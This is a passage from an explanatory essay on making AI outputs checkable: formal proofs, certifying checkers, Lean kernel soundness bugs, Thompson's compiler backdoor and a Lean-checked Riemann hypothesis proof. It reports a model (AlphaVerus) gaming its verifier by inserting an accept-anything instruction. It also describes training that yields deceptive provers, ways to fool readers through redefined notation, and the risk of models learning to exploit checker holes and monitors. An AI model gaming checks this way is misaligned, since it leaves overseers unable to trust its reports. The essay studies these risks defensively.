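For routes, timetables and many other problems built from yes-or-no choices, nobody knows how to guarantee a short certificate that a solution is optimal. A solver can still prove optimality by including a refutation, like the one for the four clauses, of the claim that a better solution exists, but the refutation can be enormous. For example, 11 pigeons cannot fit into 10 holes with one pigeon per hole. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that as the numbers of pigeons and holes grow, the shortest refutation that only combines clauses grows exponentially. Stephen Cook had already found short refutations that also define new variables, so the length of a certificate can depend heavily on which steps the checker allows.

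Philipp found that clasp, a widely used solver, sometimes declared a solution optimal when a better one existed. Clasp itself found the better solution under a different setting. The affected inputs were unusual, but the false claims of optimality looked the same as correct ones. AI agents working for Philipp modified the solver to write certificates as it ran, which added about 16% to its running time.

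Blum and Kannan's method can check some negative claims by running the program again on random test cases. Suppose a program reports that two networks, G and H, have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of their points makes them the same. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result has the same structure as G. If the networks differ, a correct program reports a match for copies of G and no match for copies of H. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network was chosen, so the program's answer fits the choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

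### Programs that arrive with proofs

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software in the 1990s, under the name *proof-carrying code*. The person who will run a program first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own part of memory. A small tool then derives a mathematical statement from the program which, if true, shows that the program obeys the policy. The program's author supplies a proof of that statement. If the checker accepts the proof, the computer can run the program at full speed without monitoring it. An attacker who alters the program in transit changes the statement too. The old proof then usually fails, and if it does prove the new statement, the altered program also obeys the policy.

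For many years the obstacle was writing the proofs. Language models suit this job well, as Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), because it hardly matters if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

Anthropic and the company Theorem tried this on a large scale in October 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 450 working years to read them.

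*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that verifies software libraries without handwritten specifications. Many libraries already come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds random data to the library to try to make it crash. The project compiles each library together with its harness and adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then automatically generates the statement that the combined program never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude writes the proof for the proof assistant Rocq. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version. The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes. Before language models, verifying one small operating-system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years.

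Each proof covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a library that reads a stream in chunks and a harness that reads only once. A user who twice reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream would run 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the stream's total length, not with the bytes left. They propose harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs that use these harnesses are harder to write because they must cover sequences of any length.

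Models have improved quickly on benchmarks that require writing a program and its proof together. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications in three languages. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. About a quarter of the successes they inspected had a specification that was too weak or badly translated. On 189 Lean tasks from the Verina collection, the best single model solved 15%. By August 2026, *P³* (2026) reported 72% on Verina for Gemini 3 Pro with a method that plans the program and the proof together, and almost 75% for another model. Better models do not account for the whole difference, because the newer systems could use Lean as they worked, while the earlier ones had only five attempts on most tasks.

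Proofs were still the weak point in *VeriContest* (2026), a May benchmark of about 1,000 programming-competition problems. The best model wrote correct ordinary programs for 97.5% of the problems but proved correct only 13.8% of the programs it was given. It completed the whole task, from plain description to verified program, for 6.8% of the problems. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) announced that the benchmark had been solved using a new verifier.

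Larger projects are harder because many parts have to fit together. *Vero* (2026) asked agents to write and prove entire software projects in Lean. The best setup fully solved 27 of the 43 projects, and none of the setups solved 10 of them. The difficulty lay more in organising the project than in any single proof. Agents can go further when people direct the work. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof that a design for a complex processor with any number of cores behaves like a simpler reference design. The agents also noticed that the complex processor's specification allowed behaviour that the reference ruled out, and proposed a correct fix.

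A verified program can still be useless in practice. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems, but only six of them passed the competition's ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The proofs were valid, but the specifications did not limit time or memory, so it makes sense to also run ordinary tests on verified programs.

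### Building tools that make an output checkable

Sometimes no verifier exists for the language an output is written in. The security company Trail of Bits had this problem when it audited the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs that it ran them correctly. Miden has its own low-level language. Its instructions take their inputs from the top of a stack of values and put the results back there, so a line of code does not name the values it works on, and a reader has to keep track of the whole stack.

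*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the company spent six months having AI agents build the missing tools. A decompiler translated the code into a more readable form, and a static analyser looked for suspicious patterns without running the code. The agents also wrote a model of the machine in Lean, which led to 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. The tools found a value that the library accepted without validation. An attacker could have used this flaw to forge digital signatures and steal users' money.

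A decompiler lengthens the trusted path, because a mistranslation could hide a fault in the original code. In Miden's language, the two branches of a condition can leave different numbers of values on the stack, which makes some procedures very hard to translate reliably. The team therefore limited the decompiler to a well-defined part of the language. After each new feature, agents translated randomly chosen procedures and compared the results with the original code. This is good testing, but anyone who reads only the translated version still has to trust the decompiler. The Lean proofs also depend on the model matching the real machine.

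Another approach, which people interested in AI alignment have discussed on online forums, is to ask an AI system for a short, readable program instead of a finished answer. The hospital, for example, could ask for a program that makes rosters instead of asking for next month's roster. It could run the program on every month of the past ten years, and ask a second AI system for an independent version to compare with it. If the system tried to favour one nurse, a rule naming that nurse would stand out in the code, while a few pleasant shifts in a finished roster would not. This makes deception harder but not impossible, since rules that look general can still be biased. The approach also works only for fairly narrow tasks, because a program that could judge any business plan would probably be as hard to understand as the AI system that wrote it.

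### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train models to produce answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had a large model solve school mathematics problems while a much smaller model learned to judge the solutions. They rewarded the large model in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in other rounds for wrong solutions that convinced it. Training the small model on both kinds of solution made it harder to fool.

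As training went on, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the large model's honest solutions but worse at judging its deceptive ones. The method therefore also produces a model skilled at misleading people, so whoever receives a solution has to know which kind of model wrote it.

A learned judge can always make mistakes. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues used a fixed checker instead. They trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors together with the coefficients that prove them. The model sometimes failed to give valid coefficients, but the checker could then reject the answer. The user doesn't need to know how the training went. This method works only for claims that have such a checker, and only if the model can't switch the checker off. Philipp mentions that the model in AlphaVerus learned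 to insert an instruction that makes the verifier accept anything that follows.

### Should everything consequential come with a proof?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs are the only dependable way to control AI systems much more capable than people. Tests cover a limited number of cases, and a very capable system could behave well in those and badly elsewhere. It could also persuade its reviewers to trust it. But no AI system, however intelligent, can write a valid proof of a false statement, and a simple program can confirm that a proof is valid. They argued that as AI systems make proofs easier to produce, people should demand them for critical software and the hardware it runs on.

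*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes not deploying the most powerful neural networks at all. People would use them to discover new methods, which the networks would then write out as ordinary programs with proofs that a checker of about 300 lines could verify. Tegmark points out that someone who invents a better way to steer a rocket can write the software without flying the rocket. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to write out a larger share of what they know. This may be true of steering rockets, but it is much less clear for recognising a tumour in a scan, since nobody has a formal specification of what a tumour looks like.

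The most developed version of the proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a certificate that, according to the world model, the system will meet the specification, or has at least a stated probability of doing so.

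Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), object that the certificate is only as reliable as the world model, which nobody can prove correct. For example, engineers can prove that an insulin pump's software never orders more than a set dose in an hour. But the amount the pump delivers also depends on its motor and valves, and whether the dose harms the patient depends on how their body responds to food, exercise and illness. No existing model predicts that response reliably enough for a proof of the patient's safety to mean much.

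Even claims about software have this difficulty. The 123 libraries' proofs assume that the processor and operating system behave as their formal models describe. But in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change bits in the next row. Attackers have exploited this effect, known as Rowhammer. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, writes that modern programs are often parts of larger systems spread across organisations that don't share their code. Anyone who verifies one part has to make simplifying assumptions about the rest.

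Supporters of guaranteed safety accept that every proof about the world depends on a model, but they reply that the model does not have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, such as a unit of insulin lowering a patient's blood sugar by anything between two plausible amounts, and the proof can cover the whole range. The system can also keep comparing its measurements with the model and switch to a simpler, safer mode when the two don't match. The assumptions are at least written down, so a diabetes specialist can dispute the range without reading any code.

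The reply works best for machines with a known safe state. A train that detects a fault can usually brake, but an insulin pump cannot simply stop, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. Its safe mode has to be a modest fixed dose, chosen using medical evidence. It is reasonable to demand a proof that the software never exceeds the dose limit, but the limit has to come from clinical trials.

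## Checking the checker

A proof that an insulin pump's software never exceeds its dose limit is only as reliable as the program that accepted the proof. That checker depends on the compiler that translated its source code into processor instructions, and on the operating system it runs on. Checking the checker requires another program, such as a second checker, which would itself need checking. This regress matters more when AI systems write the proofs, because one of their many attempts may trigger a fault in the checker that no human user ever encountered.

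### A back door that the source code does not show

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to establish what the program does. His argument relies on the fact that programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so an older version translates each new one.

Thompson began with a harmless example, the code \v, which stands for a control character in the programming language C. At first, a programmer has to write into the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. Once a compiler with this line is running, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v, because the running compiler already turns \v into 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

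An attacker can pass on a back door in the same way. The attacker first changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds code that accepts a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes both changes from the source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but the compiler in use still adds the back door to the password program and inserts both changes into any compiler it compiles. Thompson built such a compiler and let some colleagues copy it. They never found the back door, though they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself.

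David A. Wheeler worked out a reply in the 2000s, called *diverse double-compiling*. It requires the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from somewhere else:

1. Compile the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The result is an intermediate compiler. Its instructions differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
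2. Compile the same source code again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect behaves as its source code prescribes, as the intermediate compiler does, the two translate any program identically. Either one then produces a copy of the suspect when it compiles the suspect's source, so the result of step 2 matches the suspect. If the suspect contains Thompson's back door, the comparison shows a difference, because neither the intermediate compiler nor the result of step 2 contains it. The test requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same source. One that writes the time of day into its output would fail even if it had no back door.

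The second compiler must be free of code that reacts to this particular source, but it need not be trustworthy otherwise. The defender can choose it after the attacker has finished, so the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick to be sure of avoiding detection.

A match shows that the compiler does what its source code specifies, so somebody still has to read the source. In 2024, a programmer discovered a back door in xz, a widely used compression library. A co-maintainer had planted it after more than two years of useful contributions, and part of it was only in the release archives. Rebuilding the library from those archives would have reproduced the back door exactly. Wheeler's method cannot protect against a dishonest author, but it lets people check a program by reading its source code instead of a binary they cannot read.

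### How Lean narrows trust to its kernel

Lean makes a similar exchange for proofs. Most of its software is outside the trusted base, including the elaborator, which turns what people type into full formal expressions, and the tactics, which search for proofs. An AI system that writes the proof is outside it too. However they produce the proof, the result must be a *proof term*, a complete formal expression of the proof, which the kernel checks.

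In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a category of objects, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if it rained, the street is wet" is a function that turns any proof that it rained into a proof that the street is wet. Suppose a proof term applies this function to a proof that it snowed. The kernel compares the proof of rain that the function requires with the proof of snow it was given, and rejects the term. Checking a long proof involves millions of such comparisons.

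The difficult part is deciding when two expressions are the same, since the kernel has to treat 2 + 2 and 4 as equal. As Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean*, the worst cases would take impossibly long, so the kernel uses shortcuts. A shortcut that misses an equality only causes the kernel to reject a good proof. But a shortcut that treats two different things as equal can make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False by ordinary logic, so one small fault can lead the kernel to accept a proof of anything.

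The oldest way to gain confidence in a kernel is to keep it small enough for experts to read in full. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only about 400 lines. Lean's designers also wanted a small kernel, and Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added features to the kernel, mostly to make it faster, and soundness bugs appeared in the enlarged kernel. One new feature was direct support for *nested inductive types*, which describe data such as a folder that contains a list of folders. Lean 3 had translated these into simpler types before they reached the kernel.

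Another way is to write the kernel several times. Lean can export a proof term to a file, and a separate program can then check it. Chris Bailey wrote the main one, nanoda, in the programming language Rust. Two people who write checkers independently are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Finally, people can prove that a kernel is correct. Carneiro's lean4lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean, so people can state and prove theorems about the checker itself. The attempt exposed a soundness bug before the proof was complete. To save time, Lean stored a 20-bit number with each expression, showing whether the expression contained unfilled variables. If the expression was nested too deeply for the number to fit, Lean printed an error message and carried on with zero, which meant "no variables". The kernel could then treat two different expressions as equal. Carneiro found the bug because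 he could not prove that a shortcut was valid, and he worked backwards from the failed proof to an exploit.

He has less faith in ordinary testing, because soundness bugs tend to be in cases the developer never considered, and nobody writes tests for those.

### The bugs of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with help from AI, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the proof, although it was not valid.

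*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check one part of certain definitions of nested types. The old version of nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the proof had there. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

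Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug earlier, and a fix was out a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. That possibility matters to anyone who relies on several checkers, because although two programmers rarely make matching mistakes by accident, somebody who looks for a bug in each checker can build a proof that exploits both. Public bug reports make the search easier, so running old versions of a checker is riskier than it seems.

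Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the kernel's treatment of these definitions. This was a common-mode failure, so running both checkers gave no more protection for this part of the logic than running one.

Three days before the Collatz proof, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel, of which five fix soundness bugs and one fixes a possible soundness bug.

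Most of these bugs matter only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel, where it could do harm in simpler ways anyway. To prevent this, Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. According to Lean's manual, comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that confines any malicious code, and exports the proof term to a file. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on that file and confirms that the theorem is the one in the user's challenge file. Two of the August bugs, including the Collatz one, could let a false proof through comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

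Later notes for Lean record a false proof that nanoda also accepted, though the developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug. Another fault could not have been found by reading the kernel's logic, because it was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this counter overflow and use the resulting damage to produce a proof of False.

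These bugs probably didn't affect mathematicians writing ordinary proofs. The Collatz bug and the ones Selsam found can be reached only through metaprogramming, in which a file contains code that hands definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura replied that this would be a mistake, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions no matter how they reach it.

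So far, AI systems do not seem to exploit such bugs unprompted. Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* warns that if developers reward models for passing a proof checker with holes, training will favour models that find them. A model that had learned to defeat both Lean's kernel and a laboratory's monitors could probably deceive many people too.

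### What the verified kernels prove

Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, began on 30 July by asking Claude to modify nanoda so that it backed up every step with a small proof in set theory, much as a certifying algorithm backs up its answers. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

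He then aimed instead for a checker with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the checker, con-leche, and the proof under his close supervision. In October, Lean's developers began distributing con-leche with Lean, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, using roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

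The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type. The type of natural numbers becomes the set of natural numbers, a true statement becomes a set with one member, and False becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to assign a member of the empty set to that proof, but the empty set has no members. The theorem therefore guarantees that con-leche never accepts a proof of False, whatever tricks the proof contains.

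This guarantee depends on several other things, starting with the set theory being free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. No proof within Lean can therefore show unconditionally that Lean is sound. Carneiro's own earlier proof about Lean used a version of set theory that includes some extremely large sets whose existence the usual axioms cannot establish, so the assumption has to cover those sets too. Most mathematicians who study such sets expect no contradiction from them.

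The official kernel also checked the proof about con-leche. This looks circular, given the bugs found in that kernel over the summer. A kernel bug would matter only if the proof used it, which is unlikely to happen by accident, and other kernels can check the same proof. As with any specification, someone also has to read the theorem and confirm that its definitions of "accepts" and "model" are right.

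The compiler and runtime are a more practical concern. The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the compiled version, so Thompson's argument applies. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust version called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to establish that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. To get past both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching fault on the Rust side. As in Wheeler's method, neither compiler has to be perfect, as long as they don't fail in the same way.

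Timothy Chow had pointed to a gap in such arguments a year earlier in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a discussion named after a paper on auditing a large formal proof (Chow, 2025). He asked whether supposedly independent checkers might all use the same version of GMP, a popular library for arithmetic with very large numbers. If so, a bug in GMP could cause errors in all of them. De Moura lists the large-number library as one of the most likely places for any remaining bugs in con-leche, so con-ron helps catch such bugs only if it uses different software for its arithmetic.

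Lean4lean is still unfinished. Carneiro has proved that the main functions for checking expressions are correct, but his paper leaves open the treatment of inductive types and the step that adds new definitions, which any usable kernel needs. In August, de Moura wrote that completing the part on inductive types would have exposed the Collatz bug. In October, he expected the whole proof to be finished within a few months. By 3 December, Breitner had heard rumours that the underlying theory was complete, but only in an unpublished version produced by AI. The project matters even with con-leche available, because lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely that a proof about lean4lean is strong evidence about the official kernel.

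### Are stored proofs worth keeping?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's troubles come from its design. Five days after the Collatz "disproof" appeared, he argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that there is no need to store proofs. In Isabelle and HOL Light, a theorem is a special kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, and each of these functions applies a valid rule of logic. Other code can combine theorems freely, but only by calling these functions. The system can discard each step once it is done, so it uses far less memory than one that keeps the whole proof.

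Defenders of stored proofs say that a second program can check them, but Paulson said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

De Moura's account, published two days later, does not mention Paulson but contains something close to a counterexample. Nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes Selsam had found. Because these came from a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can stop a false proof, but not that one has ever protected someone who relied on a published theorem. The later false proof that nanoda also accepted supports Paulson's view. A second checker is clearly worth running, but the record does not justify treating its agreement as near certainty.

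Stored proofs also help when the author is untrusted, because an AI-written file may contain code that runs while Lean processes it. If the proof is exported as a proof term, the recipient can run that code in a sandbox and pass only the finished proof to a kernel in a separate process. De Moura considers this separation one of the main benefits of proof terms. Without a stored proof, the recipient generally has to rerun the author's script to get the theorem, and must rely on the programming language to protect the kernel from that script.

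Some of Isabelle's own developers want independent checking too. On the project's mailing list, Makarius Wenzel asked for a separately written and maintained checker for higher-order logic, the logic of Isabelle and HOL Light, and for a way to export Isabelle's proofs. Paulson replied that readable proofs offer a different kind of assurance, since a mathematician can inspect them directly, and presented this as a complement to kernels and separate checkers. Such inspection works well for a proof of ordinary length but cannot help with millions of lines.

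Paulson's other complaint is that kernels like Lean's contain too much. Developers of systems based on set theory or simple type theory assume a few basic principles and derive everything else from them, including complicated data types and recursive functions. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the derived parts cannot make the kernel unsound. Lean's kernel includes nested types, and the Collatz bug was in that part. Paulson adds that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from the kernel's handling of recursive functions. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

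Here the evidence favours him. Lean 3 kept nested types out of its kernel and had a clean record, but Lean 4 moved them in. Breitner thinks the worries about the theory of these types are overblown and suspects the intricate bookkeeping instead, but if that bookkeeping had stayed outside the kernel, it could not have produced a false theorem. Breitner has also shown that the alternative is feasible for Lean. A tool left over from his abandoned checker builds all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that they obey the expected rules. Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic as well, partly to make checkers easier to write.

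In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026), who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, discusses the reliability of Lean's logic. For mathematicians used to set theory, he cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some very large sets added. Hales finds this somewhat reassuring, which is reasonable as far as the rules are concerned. De Moura likewise stresses that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Paulson's point still holds, however, because a kernel with more rules gives programmers more code to get wrong.

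Memory is also a real problem for external checkers. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, another project has more than 50 million, and some have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura admits that the current way of running external checkers does not work at those sizes. Until that changes, the largest AI-written proofs will be the hardest to check independently.

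### From the verdict to the reader's eye

People see the kernel's verdict only as a mark on a screen, a printed message or a sentence in a paper, and any of these can mislead them even when every kernel works correctly.

Lean's editor shows blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Marc Ilunga, September 2026) includes a picture of these marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. Ilunga, who works at Trail of Bits, had found a bug in a basic function that extracts pieces of text. He stressed that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, but a reader who trusted the check marks would have come away with the same false belief as if it were.

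Check marks can mislead even without a bug. According to Lean's manual, they mean that the kernel has accepted the statement as Lean interprets it under the notation and definitions in the current file and its imports. Suppose an AI-written file redefines ≠ as a relation that holds between any two numbers. The file could then display Fermat's Last Theorem exactly as a textbook prints it and prove it in one line. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because it checks the underlying expression, in which ≠ no longer has its usual meaning. Comparing the theorem with the user's challenge file exposes this trick.

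The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk studied this weakness in 2012 and found it in many proof assistants. He proposed that after printing a formula, the system should read the text back in and confirm that it gets the same formula. If two different formulas look the same when printed, at least one of them will fail this test. The test works for any program that displays results to people. For example, a statistics office could have its software read the figures back from a finished chart and compare them with the table.

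Printed messages also change over time. Lean can list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a proof uses, which helps readers spot a proof that assumes what it was supposed to show. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind a small website. In one short test file, Lean 4.35.0 listed two axioms for a theorem about even numbers, while Lean 4.36.0 listed three for the same text. The theorem meant the same in both versions, but the newer one proved a routine fact differently. A reader comparing the website's list with a fresh one might have suspected tampering.

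The audit's more important finding was that 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files proved, even though six kernels had accepted all 26 files. Better kernels would not have caught these errors, because somebody introduced them when describing the results in words. The owners have since corrected the statements.

"Lean accepted this proof" is a claim about a run on somebody's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. He recalls on Xena that he refused to vouch for anything until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled. This was much better than taking the company's word, but it made the machine the company provided part of the trusted base.

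### Where to stop

In practice, people stop adding checks when another one would not remove a specific worry. Con-leche removes the worry about programming mistakes in the kernel, and con-ron removes most of the worry about Lean's compiler and runtime. Running both on processors from different manufacturers would guard against a faulty chip. A fourth kernel with the same arithmetic library as the others would add little, and a second proof of con-leche's theorem from the same set theory would add no evidence about whether that theory is consistent.

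The usual stopping points in a chain of checkers are not arbitrary, because they have support from outside the chain. Mathematicians have worked with set theory for more than a century, and they would probably have found a contradiction in its ordinary axioms through work unrelated to Lean. Millions of people use the same processors and compilers for other purposes and complain when these fail. The bottom of the chain can also be very small. The software distribution GNU Guix can build a collection of more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program, which a patient expert can read in full.

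How much checking a proof needs depends on how much harm an error would do and on who wrote the proof. A mathematician checking a colleague's lemma can rely on the official kernel. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) argued that for proofs by AI systems and theorems with prize money attached, an isolated check against a trusted statement should make people reasonably safe, and that the most cautious could add external checkers. He wanted developers to treat a failure of such a tool like a kernel bug, even if the fault is outside the kernel. This seems right, because a person who accepts a false theorem is equally misled whichever component failed.

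People can also put off choosing a checker until the proof is finished. Wheeler's defender gains an advantage by choosing the second compiler after the attacker has finished, and readers of a stored proof have the same advantage. If the proof's author publishes the exported file, anyone can run it through a checker that did not exist when the proof was written. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection that compares them, and the Lean community used his own checker, then only weeks old, on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An AI system searching for a flaw in the checkers can test its proof against every checker available at the time, but not against one written later.

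## A worked case: how a 17-million-line proof was accepted

Checking an important new proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published only the Lean code and a four-page note, without a paper explaining the proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

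Their certificate goes through four criteria: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published these on Xena as questions about AI-written Lean code in general. Many of the detailed figures come from Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who posted results on the day of the release (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

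### The part a person can read

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, zeta is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which is about 1.645 when s is 2. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The zeros of the extended function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Zeta is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. One of them is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

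Mathlib states this in one line of code, which Sutherland reproduces. The line covers every complex number s that meets three conditions. `riemannZeta s = 0` means that zeta of s is zero, `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and `s ≠ 1` means that s is not 1. The conclusion is `s.re = 1 / 2`, which means that the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the second condition excludes exactly the trivial zeros. The third condition excludes 1, where zeta is infinite, because Lean requires every function to return a value everywhere and Mathlib assigns one there by convention.

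A reader still has to know that "riemannZeta" is the Riemann zeta function. Mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series* proved that it equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Apart from the value at 1, only one function has both properties, so these theorems identify it however its definition is written. The same change added the statement to the library "just for fun". The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adapted the wording to suit the proof.

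Another test of the result avoids the zeta function. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew was equivalent to the hypothesis. The inequality sets an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of each whole number above 5,040. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,877. Someone who knows nothing about complex numbers can read the inequality, and its proof has passed a full run of comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs.

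The archive also proves four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. For these four theorems, a reader has to examine definitions that came with the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an explanation of what they mean, linked from Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

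### Compiling the code and exporting the proof

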